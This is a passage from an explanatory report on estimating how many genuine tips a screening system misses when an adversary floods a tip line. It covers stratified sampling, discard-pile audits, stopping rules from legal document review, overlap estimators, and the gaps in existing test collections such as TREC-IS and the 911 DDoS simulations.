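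A simulation of computer security alerts supports spreading reviews across types of report. Tong, Laszka and colleagues (2019), in *Finding Needles in a Moving Haystack*, simulated a network on which ordinary activity set off about 92,000 false alerts every half hour. In the main comparison, defenders could check 1,000. The attacker knew how they chose alerts and which ones they had checked before. Defenders who followed the detection software's fixed priorities did worse than those who divided their checks equally among the types of alert, because the attacker could choose attacks that set off low-priority alerts. A partly random policy that adjusted to the waiting alerts did about 50% better than equal division.

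The comparison with tips is imperfect because the attacker in that simulation wanted to avoid notice, while someone who floods a tip line wants to hide other people's messages. The simulation by Tong and colleagues also had no human reviewers who could be deceived by what they read. But a fixed order is similarly dangerous in both cases, because anyone who learns the order can exploit it.

Dividing random draws equally among cases could find more real tips when a flood concerns only one case. Suppose the queue covers ten cases with ten real tips each. An attacker sends 9,100 false tips about one case, and the other nine have 100 false tips each. Drawing 100 tips at random from the whole queue would find about one real tip, while drawing ten from each case would find about eight. The attacker could respond by spreading the false tips over all ten cases, but would then have fewer for each.

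### Sampling the discard pile

Testers can count the real tips a system misses in a simulated flood because they know which tips are real. An agency doesn't know this during a live flood, so it has to estimate the number by checking a random sample of the tips the system discarded.

Reading more of the tips that the software kept is no substitute for checking the ones it discarded. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) proves this with a comparison. If the software keeps the same 500 tips in two floods, but the 9,600 discarded tips are all false in one and all real in the other, someone who reads only the 500 cannot tell the two floods apart.

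As in the Utah example, checking 300 discarded tips and finding none real gives 95% confidence that less than about 1% of the pile is real. If 1% were real, the chance of finding none in the sample would be 0.99 to the 300th power, or about 5%. A pile of 9,600 could still contain about 95 real tips.

The worked example shows how weak this reassurance is. The adaptive attacker left 70 real tips in the pile, yet a sample of 300 would miss all of them about 11% of the time. In the crude flood, which left 20 real tips in the pile, the sample would miss all of them slightly more than half the time.

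Ruling out a handful of missed tips takes far more work. If staff check a share f of the pile, they miss any given real tip with probability 1 − f. If the pile contains five real tips, they miss all five with probability about (1 − f)⁵. To reduce that to 5%, they must check about 45% of the pile, or roughly 4,300 tips.

| Discarded tips checked, none real | Real tips that could remain, at 95% confidence | Time at 5 minutes a tip |
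|---|---|---|
| 59 | about 475 | 5 hours |
| 300 | about 95 | 25 hours |
| 600 | about 48 | 50 hours |
| about 4,300 | 4 | 360 hours |

Choosing tips more cleverly can't reduce the number of checks very much. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove a minimum number for any method that gives the same guarantee, even one that adjusts as it goes and can read every tip the software kept. To succeed 95% of the time when the pile contains no real tips, such a method needs at least about 1,700 checks on average.

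These calculations assume that the people checking the sample recognise every real tip. The junior lawyers rejected 34% of the documents the expert had judged relevant. If the checkers missed real tips at the same rate, a clean sample of 300 would allow for about 145 real tips instead of 95. Some tips also take days to verify, so the times in the table are minimums.

The agency must also finalize the software before it draws the sample. If staff find a missed tip, adjust the software to catch it, and then check the same sample again, the result will look better than it should. They can learn from the missed tip, but they need a new sample to measure the adjusted system.

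Courts already require similar checks in lawsuits, where each side has to hand over relevant documents. A January 2023 order made the company Deal Genius review a sample of the documents its search terms had not matched, according to a ruling reproduced by FindLaw. In an earlier case about chicken prices, *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois set out a detailed procedure. According to ACEDS's *TAR Protocol Rules the Roost*, an expert had to judge 500 documents that reviewers had accepted, 500 they had rejected and 2,000 that nobody had reviewed, without knowing which were which. A tip line should hide the origin of its sampled tips in the same way.

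Legal practice is a less reliable guide to sample size. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes an "odd fixation" on samples of 2,399 documents, which give a margin of error of two percentage points at 95% confidence. In a pile of 9,600 tips, two percentage points is 192 tips, nearly twice the number of real tips in the worked example. The actual uncertainty is much smaller when a sample contains few or no real tips, but a standard margin does not reflect this. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) criticizes vendors and commentators for grossly exaggerating how accurately such samples measure recall. An agency would do better to decide how many missed tips it could accept and calculate the sample size from that. It could also adapt the chapters for lawyers on choosing sample sizes and checking steps that exclude documents in The Future Society and IEEE's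 *Model Protocol for Electronically Stored Information (ESI)* (2023).

### Stopping too early and missing the same tips

Managers may want to use planted tips to decide when reviewers can stop. If they hide ten known real tips in the queue and end the review as soon as eight have turned up, reviewers will have found, on average, about 73% of all the real tips, rather than the 80% managers might assume.

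*Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (Lewis, Yang and Frieder, 2021) explains the error. Managers who keep checking the count and stop the first time it reaches the target will often stop when the count is high by chance. In this example, waiting for the ninth planted tip would bring the average to about 82%. An average can still hide some very poor results, so the paper also gives a stricter rule for managers who want a stated level of confidence for a single review.

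Comparing several systems with one another can also hide missed tips, because the systems may all discard the same ones. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) describes a test in which people and language models selected research papers for a review. There were 209 papers that all four original methods rejected, so nobody retrieved their full texts. A later run with GPT-5.4 selected 13 of them, and two of those deserved a full reading, but nobody knows how many of the rest of the 209 did.

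Overlap between methods can give a rough estimate of what they all missed. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from how often they catch the same animals, and *Using Chao's Estimator as a Stopping Criterion for Technology-Assisted Review* (2024) applies this idea to documents. In its simplest form, the estimate of unseen items is the square of the number found exactly once, divided by twice the number found exactly twice. If several reviewers search the queue separately, and 20 real tips are each found by only one reviewer and ten by exactly two, about 20 more probably remain. In simulations, reviews that used a cautious version of the estimate to decide when to stop found about as many relevant documents as earlier methods, with less work.

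This estimate would be too low if the attacker fooled every reviewer in the same way. The reviewers would then find mostly the same tips, and the more their finds overlap, the fewer missed tips the formula estimates. Random samples of the discard pile do not have this weakness, so the overlap method should only supplement them.

### Existing tests and their gaps

The public collection of messages closest to what a sorting test needs comes from TREC Incident Streams (TREC-IS), a series of contests for software that sorts tweets about disasters. *Incident Streams 2021 off the Deep End* (Buntain, McCreadie and Soboroff, 2022) describes 136,263 tweets from 98 crises. Paid assessors sorted them into 25 types, such as requests for rescue, and rated their priority from low to critical. According to TREC-IS, the contest ended after seven editions, but researchers can still submit results to an online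 leaderboard.

A tip line could use these tweets to test whether software recognises urgent messages, but not whether it recognises false ones, because the assessors did not record whether a tweet was true. The organisers also removed near-duplicates before releasing the tweets, which took out much of the repetition a flood test needs. Only one assessor rated each tweet, so nobody can measure how often assessors would have disagreed.

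Another weakness of the recall figures is that assessors mainly rated tweets that at least one competing system had ranked highly. In 2021 the organisers released about 34,700 tweets per crisis, but assessors rated only about 2,600 for each crisis in the evaluation. A plea for help that every system overlooked probably went unrated and so did not count against any of them. Buntain and colleagues report that early systems were fairly good at spotting news and expressions of feeling but struggled with requests for search and rescue, which are the closest match to an urgent tip.

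A successor, CrisisFACTS, tests how well software summarises posts and news about a disaster. *Multi-Query Focused Disaster Summarization via Instruction-Based Prompting* (2024) reports results for ten events in the 2023 contest. The average recall score was 7.8 out of 100, and the paper's own entry scored 16.0. Current models would probably do much better, but the low scores are still a reason to check what a summary leaves out instead of judging it by how well it reads.

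Legal document review has the best-developed methods for measuring recall, but it searches a fixed set of documents, with nobody adding thousands more each day in response to what the software does. The security simulation by Tong and colleagues includes an attacker who adapts, but no messages for people to read and believe. An agency would have to combine the recall methods from legal review with a simulated attacker who adapts.

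*9-1-1 DDoS* (Guri, Mirsky and Elovici, 2016) simulated how a flood of automated calls to the US emergency number would affect real callers. In one simulated attack on North Carolina, about 20% of landline callers and 50% of mobile callers never got through, even after four or five attempts. In a nationwide simulation, the share of callers who gave up rose from about 0.1% without an attack to 33% in a moderate one and 67% in the largest.

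That simulation tested whether the lines stayed open. It assumed that staff would recognise each false call within seconds, so it can't show how they would cope with convincing false calls. But it identifies two effects that a test using only archived tips would miss. Some real witnesses give up before their tip enters the queue, so testers should count them as missed. Others call again, which increased the volume of genuine calls by 160% in the North Carolina attack. A simulated flood should therefore include honest people who send the same tip three times, to check that the software doesn't mistake them for the attacker.
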